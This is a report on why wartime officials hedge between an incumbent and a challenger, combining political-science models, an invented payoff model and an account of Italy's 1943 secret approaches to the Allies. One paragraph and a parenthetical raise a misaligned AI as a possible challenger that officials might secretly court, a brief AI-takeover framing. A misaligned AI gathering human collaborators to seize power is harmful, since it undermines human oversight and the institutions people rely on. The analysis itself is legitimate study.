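# Hedging and double games by officials before they commit to a new power

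## What hedging and double games are

In the politics of war and regime change, hedging means continuing to serve one power while secretly building some claim on a rival's favour. The power an official serves is called the incumbent, and the rival that may replace it is the challenger. Hedging is common wherever people work under an authority they no longer expect to last.

Ordinary villagers face a version of the same problem. In *Stalking the Vietcong*, a memoir of his time as an American intelligence adviser in South Vietnam, Stuart Herrington describes what a rice farmer in the village of Hiep Hoa might do. At midnight the farmer sits under a banner at a Communist rally and plays the exploited peasant in front of a propaganda cadre. A few hours later, watched by the government's hamlet chief, he sends his children to the new government school and walks to the village office to vote. The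 local Communist guerrillas, the Vietcong, report that 90 percent of the villagers actively support the revolution. The village chief reports that more than 95 percent voted, almost all of them for anti-Communist candidates.

Both reports could be accurate, since both sides had counted the same people. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas (2006) quotes the passage to show how little anyone can learn about loyalty from people's behavior in a civil war.

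The farmer is still fence-sitting, not hedging. He gives each side only what it can compel, and he waits. If he told the cadre, without any pressure, which nights the hamlet chief slept at home, he would be hedging, because the Vietcong might remember it in his favour. Officials can hedge much further than farmers because they know more and have more to give.

### From loyalty to open defection

Kalyvas treats support in a civil war as a continuum, which runs from full association with one side, through neutrality, to full association with the other. For an official who starts out in the incumbent's service, the positions along it are roughly these:

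1. Loyalty. The official works for the incumbent and gives the challenger nothing.
2. Fence-sitting. The official does as little as possible for the incumbent, does as little as possible for the challenger if its men turn up at the door, and waits.
3. Hedging. The official goes on serving the incumbent and secretly becomes useful, or at least known, to the challenger.
4. A double game. This is sustained hedging in which the official actively deceives at least one side about dealings with the other. One discreet message through a cousin is a hedge; a year of messages, with a cover story for every trip, is a double game.
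5. Secret defection. The official actively helps the challenger against the incumbent, usually by informing, and hides it.
6. Open defection. The official switches sides where everyone can see it.

(A single line simplifies things a little. A fence-sitter gives little to anybody, whereas someone playing a double game may give a great deal to both sides. Kalyvas expects plenty of the latter in places that government and rebels control about equally.)

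The boundary between a double game and secret defection is the hardest to draw from outside, because an official doing either might leak the same document. A hedger wants to be safe whoever wins, while a secret defector has already chosen the new power and keeps quiet only because the incumbent can still punish.

A double agent works for one intelligence service or armed group while under the control of its enemy, and because of that control he does not belong on this line. F. M. Begoum, in *Observations on the Double Agent*, an article for CIA officers that the agency released in 1994, excludes "peddlers, fabricators, and others" who work for themselves, because they are not anybody's agents. So an official who deals with both sides on his own account is not a double agent, however much he may look like one. Begoum defines control as a case officer's capacity to start, change or stop an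 agent's behaviour by physical or psychological leverage, and adds that it is mostly a matter of grey areas. Some agents whom a service has caught and turned become what the trade calls "piston agents", whose attitudes change with the country they are in as they travel back and forth, and it is not obvious that anyone controls them.

### Kinds of defection, and why shared support is unwelcome

Kalyvas sorts defection into three types. Noncompliance includes complaining, dodging taxes, shirking and running away, and one person or a whole village can do it, in public or in private. Informing means giving one side information about its rival, and individuals typically do it in private. Switching sides is usually public, and both individuals and whole communities do it, as when a village sets up a militia to fight the rebels it used to feed.

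Kalyvas then reserves the word "defection" for active collaboration with the rival, which leaves noncompliance out, and the same usage applies here. (Those in power are often less careful. They tend to construe shirking as help to the enemy, and they have some reason to worry about it, since noncompliance that goes unpunished can set off more serious disobedience.)

Informing is the type closest to hedging. It requires knowledge of one side and access to the other at the same time. Officials have this knowledge because of their jobs and lose most of it when they leave, so a challenger will often learn more from an informant who stays in office than from an official who defects. A challenger doesn't need many such informants. Kalyvas notes that the Vietcong were satisfied with one or two secret collaborators in a hamlet that the government controlled.

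This helps explain a preference that Kalyvas finds in both governments and rebels. Ideally they want complete and exclusive support from everybody, but in practice they seek active help from a few people and passive but exclusive help from the rest. They prefer incomplete but exclusive support to support that people share with the enemy, including neutrality and hedging. By this ranking, a government would prefer a lazy clerk who has no contact with the enemy to a brilliant one who also writes to the other side. At a minimum, an armed power asks people not to betray it to its enemy. Soldiers can need more than silence, however. An officer of the Sandinista army in Nicaragua explained that "what kills directly is the tongue", meaning that he would die in an ambush if nobody warned him of it.

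But armed powers also prefer a little collaboration to none, and a little is often all a challenger can hope for from an official inside the enemy's administration. It therefore has good reason to encourage divided loyalty in its rival's ranks, even though it does not tolerate it in its own.

### How to recognise a hedge

Officials are hedging when they still do their jobs, have a hidden tie to the rival, and can still deny or drop that tie. All three conditions must hold at once, and similar cases lack at least one of them.

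An official who no longer does the job is an exile or a recruit. One who does the job but has no tie to a rival may be a malcontent, or even a saboteur, but he isn't hedging. In *Defection in Silence*, Sahib Jafarov studies such people in the Soviet Union and Turkey, powerful insiders who look loyal while they use covert tactics to weaken the ruler's authority. Some of them may have had an understanding with a rival, but covert subversion doesn't require one, so "defection in silence" and hedging overlap only in part.

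At first an official can deny helping the challenger, by disowning the go-between or giving an innocent reason for having released a prisoner. Each further favour makes the denial less believable and gives the challenger something to use against him. Kalyvas retells the case of a Nicaraguan peasant who wanted no part in the war, but met some contra rebels by chance in the forest and gave them food. He gradually became their courier. Two years later, under pressure from both the contras and State Security, he was a full-time fighter, though he had never made a specific decision to collaborate.

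### Why motive is hard to read

Suppose a deputy police chief secretly warns the challenger about a coming raid, asks for secrecy, and stays in his post. He may be a self-interested hedger who wants to survive the war and still have a job afterward. He may be a principled resister who thinks the incumbent is criminal and stays because he can do the most damage to it from police headquarters. Or his own service may have told him to send the warning.

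Begoum calls a person of the last kind a provocation agent. Such a man says he works for the enemy and offers to change sides, but conceals that the enemy ordered the offer. He is also likely to conceal a second line of communication with his real masters. Accurate information doesn't prove that his offer is sincere. According to Begoum, Soviet services were willing to sacrifice valuable information through an important double agent so that the other side would trust him. But a service can't turn every volunteer away, because some of the CIA's best operations began with one.

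Later events may not show which of these people was which. If the challenger starts to lose, the self-interested hedger should go quiet and the resister should carry on, but the planted agent will do whatever his service tells him, which may well be to carry on too. If the challenger wins, everyone who ever sent it a message has a reason to say he was a resister all along.

Outsiders with less at stake don't judge motives much better. Kalyvas observes that writers who favour the rebels in a civil war treat help to the rebels as sincere and help to the government as coerced, and that writers who favour the government do the reverse, often on the same evidence. Where good records of individual motives survive, they tend to show a mixture. Kalyvas cites a study of judicial files on the Milice, the collaborationist militia in wartime France, which found that close to 5 percent of the men had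 joined out of conviction and between a quarter and a third to escape forced labour in Germany. Those men had enlisted openly and a court later examined their reasons, whereas officials who hedge in secret leave much less evidence.

### Preference falsification

People under pressure misreport what they want. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) calls this preference falsification, which means expressing a preference in public that differs from the one held in private. He defines a person's private preference as the position they would take in a secret ballot. The relevant form here is publicly expressing a loyalty one does not feel.

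Kuran used the idea to explain why revolutions take everyone by surprise. In his model each person has a private preference $x$ between 0 (the government's programme) and 1 (the opposition's), and must publicly back one or the other. Let $S$ be the share of society that the person expects to side publicly with the opposition, with influential people counting for more. The person declares for the opposition when

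$$F(S) + N(x) > f(1-S) + N(1-x).$$

Here $F$ and $f$ are the personal rewards of being a known supporter of the opposition and of the government, respectively, and each grows with that side's following. $N$ is the satisfaction of being honest about oneself, which increases as the public stance gets closer to the private one. Kuran leaves out the person's hopes for the country because he assumes that one individual has a negligible effect on the outcome.

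When $S$ is small, even people who strongly dislike the government will publicly support it. As $S$ rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so people with milder and milder objections change sides, which raises $S$ further for everybody else. A government can therefore look unshakeable shortly before it falls. In September 1977, sixteen months before the end of the Iranian monarchy, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. The model also explains why the Shah's supporters left him at different times. Those who privately preferred him most had to misrepresent their views the most to change sides, and some refused to do so even after he had gone.

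Preference falsification and hedging can each occur without the other. A clerk who hates the regime and applauds it every day, but has never spoken to its enemies, is falsifying a preference without hedging. A general who wants his side to win, but secretly messages the enemy because he thinks his side will lose, is hedging even though his public loyalty is genuine. In Kuran's model, each person makes a single declaration to everyone, whereas a hedger makes two to different audiences, and the secret one may not be the honest one. Kuran also assumes that no individual affects the outcome, which looks doubtful for someone like the commander of a capital's garrison.

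### Hedging for oneself and hedging for the state

Most academic writing on hedging is about countries. Kuik and Rozman (2020), in *Introduction*, describe hedging as a rational actor seeking insurance when stakes and uncertainty are both high. Their examples include selling a crop, backing a candidate in a party contest and dealing with a great power. Kuik (2026), in *Theorizing Hedging*, argues that states hedge much as commodity traders, politicians and people in competitive organisations do, and that hedging is what countries other than the great powers most often do under uncertainty.

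The logic of insurance may well apply to both governments and individual officials, but the official's relationship to the incumbent differs. When a government hedges between two great powers, the diplomats who carry its messages are following orders, and the country is supposed to benefit. An official who hedges for himself deceives his employer to protect his own life or career. Both kinds of hedging can happen at the same meeting. A government allied to a losing power may secretly send an envoy to the enemy, as Hungary's did in 1943, and the envoy could also use the meeting to seek favor for himself.

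The challenger in all these cases is a state or an armed movement, but it could also be a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. If officials or company executives came to believe such a system might one day hold power, would some of them keep their posts and quietly make themselves useful to it, long before anyone joined it openly?

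## Why an official hedges instead of staying loyal or defecting

An official who thinks the challenger may win can stay loyal, hedge or defect openly. Each course works out well in some futures and badly in others, so his choice depends mainly on how likely he thinks those futures are and how much a wrong guess would hurt him. The payoff model below is an illustration made for this report. Its numbers are invented, and only their rough proportions matter.

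### A payoff model

Let $p$ be the official's estimate of the chance that the challenger wins, and let $q$ be the chance that the incumbent discovers the hedging and punishes it. Outcomes range from −100 (prison or death) to 100 (life and career intact on the winning side).

A loyal official gets 100 if the incumbent wins. If the challenger wins, he gets 0, because he loses his post but survives. An open defector gets 100 if the challenger wins and −100 if the incumbent wins. A hedger who escapes detection gets 100 if the incumbent wins, because he appears to have been loyal. If the challenger wins, he gets $r$, which is normally less than 100 because challengers tend to give more to people who risked more and may break their promises. A hedger whom the incumbent catches gets −100, whoever wins later.

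The expected payoffs are then

$$\text{Loyalty} = 100(1-p)$$

$$\text{Open defection} = 100p - 100(1-p) = 200p - 100$$

$$\text{Hedging} = (1-q)\,[100(1-p) + rp] - 100q$$

With $r = 60$ and $q = 0.05$, hedging comes to $90 - 38p$, and the choices compare like this:

| Chance of challenger victory ($p$) | Loyalty | Hedging | Open defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90 | 86 | −80 |
| 0.30 | 70 | 79 | −40 |
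| 0.50 | 50 | 71 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 63 | 40 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 56 | 80 |

Hedging is the best choice from $p \approx 0.16$ to $p \approx 0.80$, the hedging range. An official who gives the challenger a one-in-five chance still expects his own side to win, and probably says so sincerely, but he already does better by hedging than by staying loyal. An official who gives the challenger a three-in-four chance still does better by staying in his post and hedging than by defecting.

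For any $q$ and $r$, hedging beats both alternatives when

$$\frac{200q}{r(1-q)+100q} \;<\; p \;<\; \frac{200(1-q)}{200+(1-q)(100-r)}.$$

No value of $p$ satisfies both conditions once the detection risk $q$ exceeds $r/(200+r)$, which is about 0.23 when $r = 60$. At $q = 0.30$, the official therefore stays loyal until $p$ is about 0.67 and then defects without hedging first.

| Detection risk ($q$) | Hedging range when $r = 60$ |
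|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 to 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.16 to 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.31 to 0.76 |
| 0.20 | 0.59 to 0.69 |
| 0.30 | none |

A higher risk of detection narrows the range in which officials hedge, mostly from the lower end. As $q$ rises from 0.05 to 0.20, the point at which hedging starts moves from 0.16 to 0.59, while the point at which officials switch from hedging to defection moves only from 0.80 to 0.69. Better policing therefore mainly makes officials hedge later. It also has a drawback for the incumbent, because an official at $p = 0.75$ who would have kept hedging at a low risk of detection now defects openly.

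A more generous challenger widens the range in both directions. With $q$ at 0.05, raising $r$ from 20 to 90 changes the range from 0.42–0.69 to 0.11–0.91. More officials contact the challenger, but fewer defect openly, because secret supporters can expect to do almost as well as open ones. A challenger that needs open defections should therefore reward them visibly more than secret support.

### Why long hedging needs a very low risk

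In these formulas $q$ is the risk of detection over the whole period of hedging, so small monthly risks add up. A risk of 1 percent a month comes to $1 - 0.99^{24}$, or about 21 percent, over 24 months, which narrows the range for hedging to about 0.625 to 0.68. A few months later the range disappears. At 5 percent a month it disappears within half a year. To keep the total risk over two years down to 5 percent, an official needs a monthly risk of about 0.2 percent.

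(This assumes that each month carries the same independent risk, which is crude. An official who has survived a year may have an unusually careful go-between, in which case the next year is safer than the first. On the other hand, he has left a year's worth of witnesses.)

The risk also depends more on what the official does than on how long he hedges. An official who sends one message and then goes silent for two years takes most of his risk in the first week, although the police could still arrest the courier later. If the model is roughly right, hedges that last for years should involve little communication or occur where the incumbent's police are weak or prefer not to look.

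An official who decides month by month whether to keep hedging can end up taking a total risk that he would have refused at the outset. Two years at a 1 percent risk per month looks like a poor plan for almost everybody at the start. But an official who has already survived 23 months faces only the next month's 1 percent, and if he thinks the war is about to end, continuing seems well worth the risk. If he keeps expecting the war to end next month, he can go on like this for years.

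### The option value of waiting

So far the official has had only one chance to choose. In reality he can often wait a month and choose again, and by then he may know more. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of being able to decide later with better information.

Suppose an official puts $p$ at 0.70 and the police watch him so closely that he cannot hedge. If he had to choose today, he should defect, since the formulas put defection at 40 and loyalty at 30. But he knows that the two armies will fight a major battle next month. He gives the challenger two chances in three of winning, which would raise $p$ to 0.95, and one chance in three of losing, which would lower it to 0.20. (The weighted average is 0.70, his current estimate.) If he waits, he can defect after a challenger victory, which would be worth 90, or stay loyal after a defeat, which would be worth 80. Waiting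 is therefore worth about 87, more than twice as much as defecting today.

That sum overstates the value of waiting, because it assumes that the challenger will treat the official just as well after the battle as before it. If a stranger who arrives the day after can expect only 30 rather than 100, the value of waiting falls to about 42, hardly better than defecting at once.

If the official also has a secret channel that carries a 1 percent risk of detection for the month, and the earlier contact is enough for the challenger to treat him as an early friend, waiting is worth about 85, double its value without the channel. Much of the appeal of a hedge may come from the terms on which it lets him defect later, more than from whatever the challenger would give a man who hedged to the end.

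The example leaves out some ways waiting can fail. The front may cut the official off from the challenger, or his superiors may transfer him to a post where he has nothing to offer.

### Wanting to be on the winning side

*Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition* (Powell 2017) models a problem similar to the official's, in which a third party watches two others fight and may take a side. In a war of attrition, the fighting harms both sides until one gives up and loses. Each side in Powell's model also has private information. The third party cares which side wins, and if it joins one, it also wants to be on the winning side. It also gains or loses something for as long as the fighting lasts.

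Powell finds a "boomerang" effect that tends to make such a third party's choice unpredictable and coalitions unstable, so the third party may not join whoever looks stronger. The structure of a war of attrition suggests how this could happen. If everyone expects the third party to join side A, a moderately determined side B has good reason to give up before that happens. So if B is still fighting when the third party is due to choose, B is probably tougher than it looked, and joining it becomes more attractive.

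For officials, this means $p$ depends partly on what each side expects the undecided to do. An observer who concludes from troop counts that a border province's governor must be about to change sides could therefore be wrong.

An official may also hedge because the fighting is profitable. One who draws a salary from the incumbent and gifts from the challenger may want neither to win soon, and the payoff model has no term for this. Unlike Powell's third party, which starts outside the war, an official starts on one side and can secretly court the other.

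Powell also warns that the effects of intervention are hard to estimate from data because third parties choose whether and when to intervene, so the wars they enter differ from those they avoid. The same caution applies to officials. If most officials who helped a challenger helped one who won, their help may have mattered, or they may just have been good at picking winners.

### Why able lieutenants are dangerous

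A subordinate who estimates $p$ well can be a problem for his ruler. In a model by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, a dictator appoints a chief minister, or vizier, who may betray him to an outside enemy. A more capable vizier is better at telling a strong enemy from a weak one, so he is also better at judging when treason would benefit him.

The payoff model can reproduce the idea. Suppose that $p$ is equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.90, and that hedging is too dangerous. A dull vizier cannot tell which value is correct, so he treats $p$ as 0.50 and stays loyal, because loyalty is then worth 50 to him and defection is worth 0. An able vizier can tell, so he stays loyal when $p$ is 0.10 and defects when it is 0.90, for an average payoff of 85. He therefore betrays his ruler exactly when the ruler most needs him, which the dull vizier never does.

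The ruler can't easily buy the vizier's loyalty. At $p = 0.90$, defection is worth 80, and the vizier has only a one in ten chance of receiving a reward that the ruler promises to pay after winning. To match the value of defection, the ruler would have to promise 800 instead of the 100 he used to offer.

As McMahon and Slantchev (2015) recount in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, Egorov and Sonin's ruler responds by hiring a less competent vizier, who is more likely to stay loyal and therefore costs less. The ruler avoids hiring a complete fool, because a fool would waste resources on enemies too weak to matter.

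But if a safe secret channel exists, the dull vizier becomes a problem too. He can only guess that $p$ is 0.50, and at $q = 0.05$ he gets 71 from hedging and 50 from loyalty. The able vizier knows whether $p$ is 0.10 or 0.90, and he doesn't hedge in either case. A ruler who appoints dull viziers may therefore avoid well-timed treason but get a good deal of hedging instead.

McMahon and Slantchev make a different criticism, that competence in Egorov and Sonin's model has nothing to do with the ability to defeat the enemy. If a mediocre vizier makes defeat more likely, the ruler has much less reason to save money by hiring one. This objection looks strong for generals but weaker for an intelligence chief or a foreign minister, whose job is mostly to judge the enemy.

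In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, a 2013 column for The Moscow Times, Sonin called the model a "toy model", comparable to the model of the atom used in school physics courses. Such models give a rough idea of how something works but are often impractical for precise estimates and forecasts. The payoff model here is even simpler.

Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* previews a later theory, written with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the ruler faces no outside enemy but the vizier himself may try to seize power. Rulers generally recruit deputies who are neither too incompetent nor too competent, and the least capable rulers do best with no regular deputy at all. Gehlbach's example is Idi Amin of Uganda, who frequently served as his own defence minister. Very able rulers can risk appointing able deputies, as Kemal Atatürk could in Turkey. A vizier in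 this theory has no one to hedge toward, but real officials, at least those who command troops, can also attempt a coup.

### What the new regime does with the old one's people

Whether a stronger challenger makes officials more or less loyal depends on what happens to them if the challenger wins. Two theories of armies and dictators give opposite answers, largely because they assume different outcomes for the officials.

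In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general with competence $\theta$ and military resources $m$ decides whether to stage a coup, and then somebody has to face an external threat of size $T$. Supreme power is worth 1 to him, his present position is worth $b$, and a coup costs him $c$. The ruler's own defences count as 1. His expected payoffs are

$$\text{Loyalty} = b\,\frac{\theta m}{\theta m + T}, \qquad \text{Coup} = \frac{\theta m}{\theta m + 1}\cdot\frac{\theta m}{\theta m + T} - c.$$

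The fraction containing $T$ appears in both payoffs because a general who seizes power inherits the ruler's enemy. Take $b = 0.5$, $\theta = 1$, $m = 2$ and $c = 0.1$. Against a small threat ($T = 1$), a coup is worth 0.34 and loyalty 0.33, so he slightly prefers the coup. Against a large one ($T = 4$), a coup is worth 0.12 and loyalty 0.17, so he stays loyal. The larger threat reduces the value of holding power but doesn't change what he loses by staging a coup ($c$).

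In this model, a grave threat that everyone understands makes the army safer for the ruler. The army becomes dangerous to him when the general knows more than he does. If the ruler equips the general for $T = 4$ and the general privately knows that $T = 1$, the general has both the means and the motive for a coup.

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the general can't make a separate peace with the external enemy, and he gets nothing if it wins, whatever he did beforehand. Soldiers do have that possibility in Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022), where they can stage a coup or simply fail to defend the ruler against a popular uprising or a rebellion. Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact, and so have little reason to save the ruler. A competent army stays loyal only when the outside movement is radical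 enough to threaten the existence of everyone in the regime's elite.

The payoff model can include Paine's point with one more term. Let $s$ be what a loyal official keeps if the challenger wins, which so far has been 0. Again with $r = 60$ and $q = 0.05$, raising $s$ to 40 moves the start of the hedging range from 0.16 to 0.45. At $s = 50$ the range disappears. An officer whose skills every government needs has no reason to take risks for insurance he already has. He can avoid committing to either side, respond slowly when the ruler calls on him, and wait for the new minister to contact him.

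A secret policeman whom the rebels have promised to hang is in a very different position. If $s$ is −100 but the challenger would still give a useful hedger 60, his hedging range starts at about 0.06. He has more reason than almost anyone to get in touch early. If the challenger intends to kill him whatever he does, then $r$ is −100 as well, hedging never pays, and he fights to the end. (An AI challenger might treat former officials in ways that fit neither case.)

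The incentive to hedge therefore depends on the difference between the reward for hedging and $s$, what the official would have received without taking any risk. A challenger that offers a general amnesty raises $s$ for everyone. It might well face less resistance from the incumbent's officials as a result, but also have fewer secret allies among them.

### When officials misjudge the odds

Real officials don't know $p$ and can be badly wrong about it. Simple uncertainty doesn't complicate the one-time model, because the payoffs are linear in $p$. An official who thinks $p$ is equally likely to be 0.30 or 0.50 should act as if it were 0.40.

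Misjudging $p$ matters, but some errors do much more harm than others. An official who hedges because he thinks $p$ is 0.40, when it is 0.10, loses about 4 points compared with staying loyal. One who stays loyal because he thinks $p$ is 0.10, when it is 0.60, loses 27 points. When the risk of detection is low, a nervous official who hedges too soon loses little.

Bias across a whole government is more serious. Where everyone publicly applauds the ruler, officials may all underestimate the opposition, much as the CIA did when it judged the Shah secure in 1977. When the truth comes out, $p$ can go from 0.10 to 0.85 in a week. An official who updates that quickly skips the hedging range and goes straight from sincere loyalty to open defection. Hedging requires time as well as doubt, so it should be more common in slow, foreseeable defeats than in sudden collapses.

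The ruler can misjudge $p$ too. McMahon and Slantchev stress that armies sometimes have less incentive to stay loyal than the ruler suspects, because the army and the ruler hold different beliefs about the threat. A ruler who thinks victory is certain has no reason to suspect his deputy is hedging.

### Conscience and fear

Many officials would say that such calculations play no part in their decisions. Some would be deeply ashamed to write to the enemy, and others think their own government is criminal and would help its enemies whatever the odds.

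The model can account for some of this by assigning points to conscience. If any dealing with the challenger brings an official 20 points of shame, he starts hedging at $p = 0.48$ instead of 0.16. If helping the challenger brings him 20 points of satisfaction, he hedges even when $p$ is zero. This resister and an ordinary self-interested official both hedge when $p$ is between 0.16 and 0.80, so their different motives lead to different behavior only when $p$ is below 0.16.

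If the points awarded for shame or satisfaction can be chosen freely, the model can fit any behaviour and so explains nothing. It is useful only if changes in $p$, $q$ or $r$ predict changes in what people do. They predict nothing about someone who would keep his oath, or betray it, whatever the consequences, so the model is the wrong tool for such cases.

Fear of something specific is easier to include in the calculation. If the incumbent would also punish the hedger's family, so that detection means losing 300 points instead of 100, the range at $q = 0.05$ shrinks to between 0.32 and 0.76. A frightened person may also simply freeze. An official too terrified of both sides to think about either will look like one who has carefully calculated that hedging is best.

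### When hedging changes who wins

The model takes $p$ as given, which is reasonable for a clerk but not for the commander of the capital's garrison. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) drops this assumption. In its model, a subordinate chooses how loyal to be in each period, and his choice determines the dictator's probability of survival.

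Suppose the garrison commander's open defection would raise the challenger's chances by 30 percentage points. With $r = 60$ and $q = 0.05$, he stops hedging and defects at $p \approx 0.55$, whereas an official without influence waits until $p$ reaches 0.80. Powerful officials should therefore hedge for a shorter part of the war than minor ones, if they know how powerful they are.

These payoffs also put the hedger in conflict with the challenger he is courting. As long as $r$ is below 100, he does better if the incumbent wins, because he then keeps everything. He therefore wants to help the challenger enough to be remembered but too little to affect the result, whereas an open defector needs the challenger to win and will do all he can for it. A challenger should thus expect its secret supporters to give little of the help that could decide the outcome.

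Many small favours can still add up, which the model doesn't capture because it covers only one official at a time. Suppose each of fifty officials would add half a percentage point to the challenger's chances by hedging. If none of them hedges, $p$ is 0.15, which is just too low to make hedging worthwhile, and each can expect 85 from loyalty. If all of them hedge, $p$ is 0.40 and each can expect about 75. They are all worse off, but none wants to stop hedging, because loyalty at 0.40 is worth only 60. Both situations are stable, and the formulas don't determine which one a government will be in. Rumours about who has already made contact could decide it. If some of the fifty are policemen, $q$ may fall as well.

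## Opening a secret channel: Italy in 1943

In July 1943 British and American armies landed in Sicily. On 25 July King Victor Emmanuel III dismissed Italy's dictator, Benito Mussolini, and made Marshal Pietro Badoglio head of the government. Badoglio announced that Italy would continue the war at Germany's side. Less than two weeks later, two of his diplomats told the British that Italy wanted to leave the war.

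Garland and Smyth (1993), in *Sicily and the Surrender of Italy*, the US Army's official history, follow these contacts sometimes hour by hour. Germany was Italy's ally, not its ruler, but it had troops in the country and could arrest the government, so it takes the incumbent's place here and the Allies are the challenger. Badoglio's government hedged on behalf of the state, with the king's consent, though only a handful of officials knew. (Much of the Italian side of the story comes from memoirs by men who blamed one another afterwards. Garland and Smyth call one general's account of a key episode "quite fantastic".)

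### The first feelers

According to Garland and Smyth's chapter *Dissolution of the Rome-Berlin Axis*, Badoglio would have preferred to leave the war with Germany's consent. He asked Hitler to meet the king, but Hitler saw no need for a meeting. General Efisio Marras, the attaché who delivered the request on 30 July, did not dare reach for his handkerchief because three of Hitler's men faced him with their hands on the revolvers in their pockets.

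The new foreign minister, Raffaele Guariglia, wanted to approach the Allies directly, and that same evening he tried to reach them through their diplomats at the Vatican. The British minister there, Sir D'Arcy Osborne, had a code that both the Italians and the Germans could read. The Americans could send dispatches safely through Switzerland or Portugal, but only slowly. Guariglia would therefore have to send someone to meet the Allies in person.

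Guariglia picked the Marchese Blasco Lanza d'Ajeta, a counsellor at the Italian embassy to the Holy See. D'Ajeta spoke English, and his godmother was married to the American under secretary of state. He was also of middling rank, so the Germans were unlikely to wonder about his transfer to neutral Lisbon. He took a large suitcase of Foreign Office papers to keep them out of German hands, and Roman society concluded that he was rescuing Countess Ciano's jewels. Osborne gave him a letter of introduction to his own cousin, Sir Ronald Hugh Campbell, the British ambassador in Lisbon.

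On 4 August, as a sign of good faith, D'Ajeta gave Campbell the name, strength and position of each German unit in Italy from memory. He explained that he had no power to negotiate and asked the British not to misread a coming conference between Italian and German ministers. He said it would produce a statement that Italy was still Germany's active ally, but that this would be "only pretence". He also hoped that the Allies would not heap abuse on the king and Badoglio, although a little would help them keep up appearances with the Germans. Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, relayed the story to President Roosevelt in a telegram, *Prime Minister Churchill to President Roosevelt*. Churchill thought it valuable inside information, but he complained that D'Ajeta had never mentioned peace terms and had merely pleaded for rescue.

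The other envoy, Alberto Berio, went to Tangier, supposedly to replace Badoglio's son as consul general. On 5 August he told the British consulate that Italy was willing to negotiate. He too was to ask that the Allied press keep attacking Badoglio, to deceive the Germans. D'Ajeta never received an official answer, but on 13 August the Allies replied to Berio that they would not negotiate and that Italy must surrender unconditionally before they stated any terms.

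In *The QUADRANT Conference and the Quebec Memorandum*, Garland and Smyth compare these exchanges to two people talking to each other in their sleep. The Italians explained that they were not free to surrender, while the Allies told them to surrender. Some of the coldness was suspicion, since Churchill had noticed that Badoglio "admits he is going to double-cross someone". But the two envoys had also gone to diplomats, and officials who hedge by offering military secrets get little credit if the secrets don't reach someone who can use them. Nobody told General Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied commander in the Mediterranean, about either envoy, though his staff were then considering a landing near Naples and could have used the list that D'Ajeta had spent hours learning.

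### Cover and credentials

Giuseppe Castellano, a general who had helped to plot Mussolini's overthrow, wanted Italian officers to talk directly to Allied officers. He ran the military office of General Vittorio Ambrosio, chief of the Italian high command, and he thought that Italy should change sides instead of surrendering. On 10 August the king agreed to send an emissary but refused to provide credentials or written instructions. The king could therefore disown the mission more easily, but the Allies had less reason to believe in it.

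Castellano needed a cover story that explained why he was crossing Europe and when he would be back. He joined a party of Italian officials going to Lisbon to meet the ship bringing home the ambassador to Chile. He travelled as "Signor Raimondi" of the Ministry of Exchange and Currency, with a passport in that name. The ship and the party were both real, so anyone who checked would have found them. The route also ran through Madrid, where on 15 August, while the others were visiting the Prado museum, Castellano took aside a consul in the party, Franco Montanari, revealed who he was, and brought him to the British embassy as his interpreter.

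(A British commander's despatch printed in The Gazette describes the same cover and calls the trip the first good opportunity to reach the Allies without German knowledge. That is a little hard on D'Ajeta and Berio, who had both got through.)

Castellano's cover slowed him down. He had to wait for a ship that was several days late, and Campbell advised him to go home by train with the party rather than by plane. He left Rome on 12 August and returned on the 27th, though the negotiation took only one night.

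Castellano carried a letter of introduction from Osborne to Sir Samuel Hoare, the British ambassador in Madrid, and Hoare wrote him another to Campbell. An impostor could have carried Osborne's letter, but the Foreign Office could check it with Osborne without Castellano's knowledge, and had done so by 18 August. Osborne had also obtained a signed statement from Badoglio that Castellano was authorised to speak for him, so Castellano did not have to carry that very dangerous document past the Germans.

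Even so, the Allied officers who met him wondered why he had no written instructions of his own. (A newspaper report of September 1943, *Moves Preceding Armistice*, has him presenting "credentials from Marshal Badoglio" in Madrid. The official history, which draws on the telegrams, is probably the better guide.)

Castellano told Hoare that Italy would accept unconditional surrender if it could join the Allies in fighting the Germans. He left, decided he hadn't been explicit enough, and returned to ask whether Eisenhower might send a senior staff officer to Lisbon. Hoare urged London to take the offer seriously, if only for the intelligence it might yield.

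### The Quebec terms and the Lisbon meeting

Churchill and Roosevelt were meeting in Quebec when Hoare's report arrived. On 17 August their military chiefs drew up the Quebec Memorandum, a set of instructions for Eisenhower. He was to send two officers to Lisbon with military armistice conditions, the "short terms", and to say that political and economic conditions would follow. He could not bargain or reveal his plans, but he could later soften the terms in proportion to the help Italy gave against Germany.

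In the payoff model's notation, the Allies left the reward $r$ open and promised that it would grow with the help Italy gave after the surrender. This suited the Allies because they did not have to trust Badoglio or give him anything in advance, and they could keep telling their public that they had made no bargain. The Italians had to take the whole risk first and rely on the Allies to be generous afterwards.

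Castellano met Eisenhower's chief of staff, General Walter B. Smith, and his intelligence chief, Brigadier Kenneth Strong, at the British embassy in Lisbon at 10 p.m. on 19 August. *The Surrender Preliminaries* covers the next nine hours. Smith began by saying he would present the terms on which Eisenhower would stop fighting, and that Italy had to accept them unconditionally. Castellano, somewhat surprised, said he had come to discuss how Italy could join the war against Germany. Smith replied that only governments could decide that. He read out the terms, then the paragraph that made leniency depend on Italy's help against Germany.

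When they turned to military matters, Strong asked about German troop positions. Castellano answered in general terms until he saw how accurate Strong's map already was, and then gave detailed locations to show his good faith. Information that the challenger already has is of little use to it except as a check on whether an informant is lying, and a planted agent could also pass that check. Smith and Strong found Castellano earnest and believed that he hated the Germans. They were less impressed by his talk of honour, which seemed at odds with his account of how the plotters against Mussolini had double-crossed one of their own.

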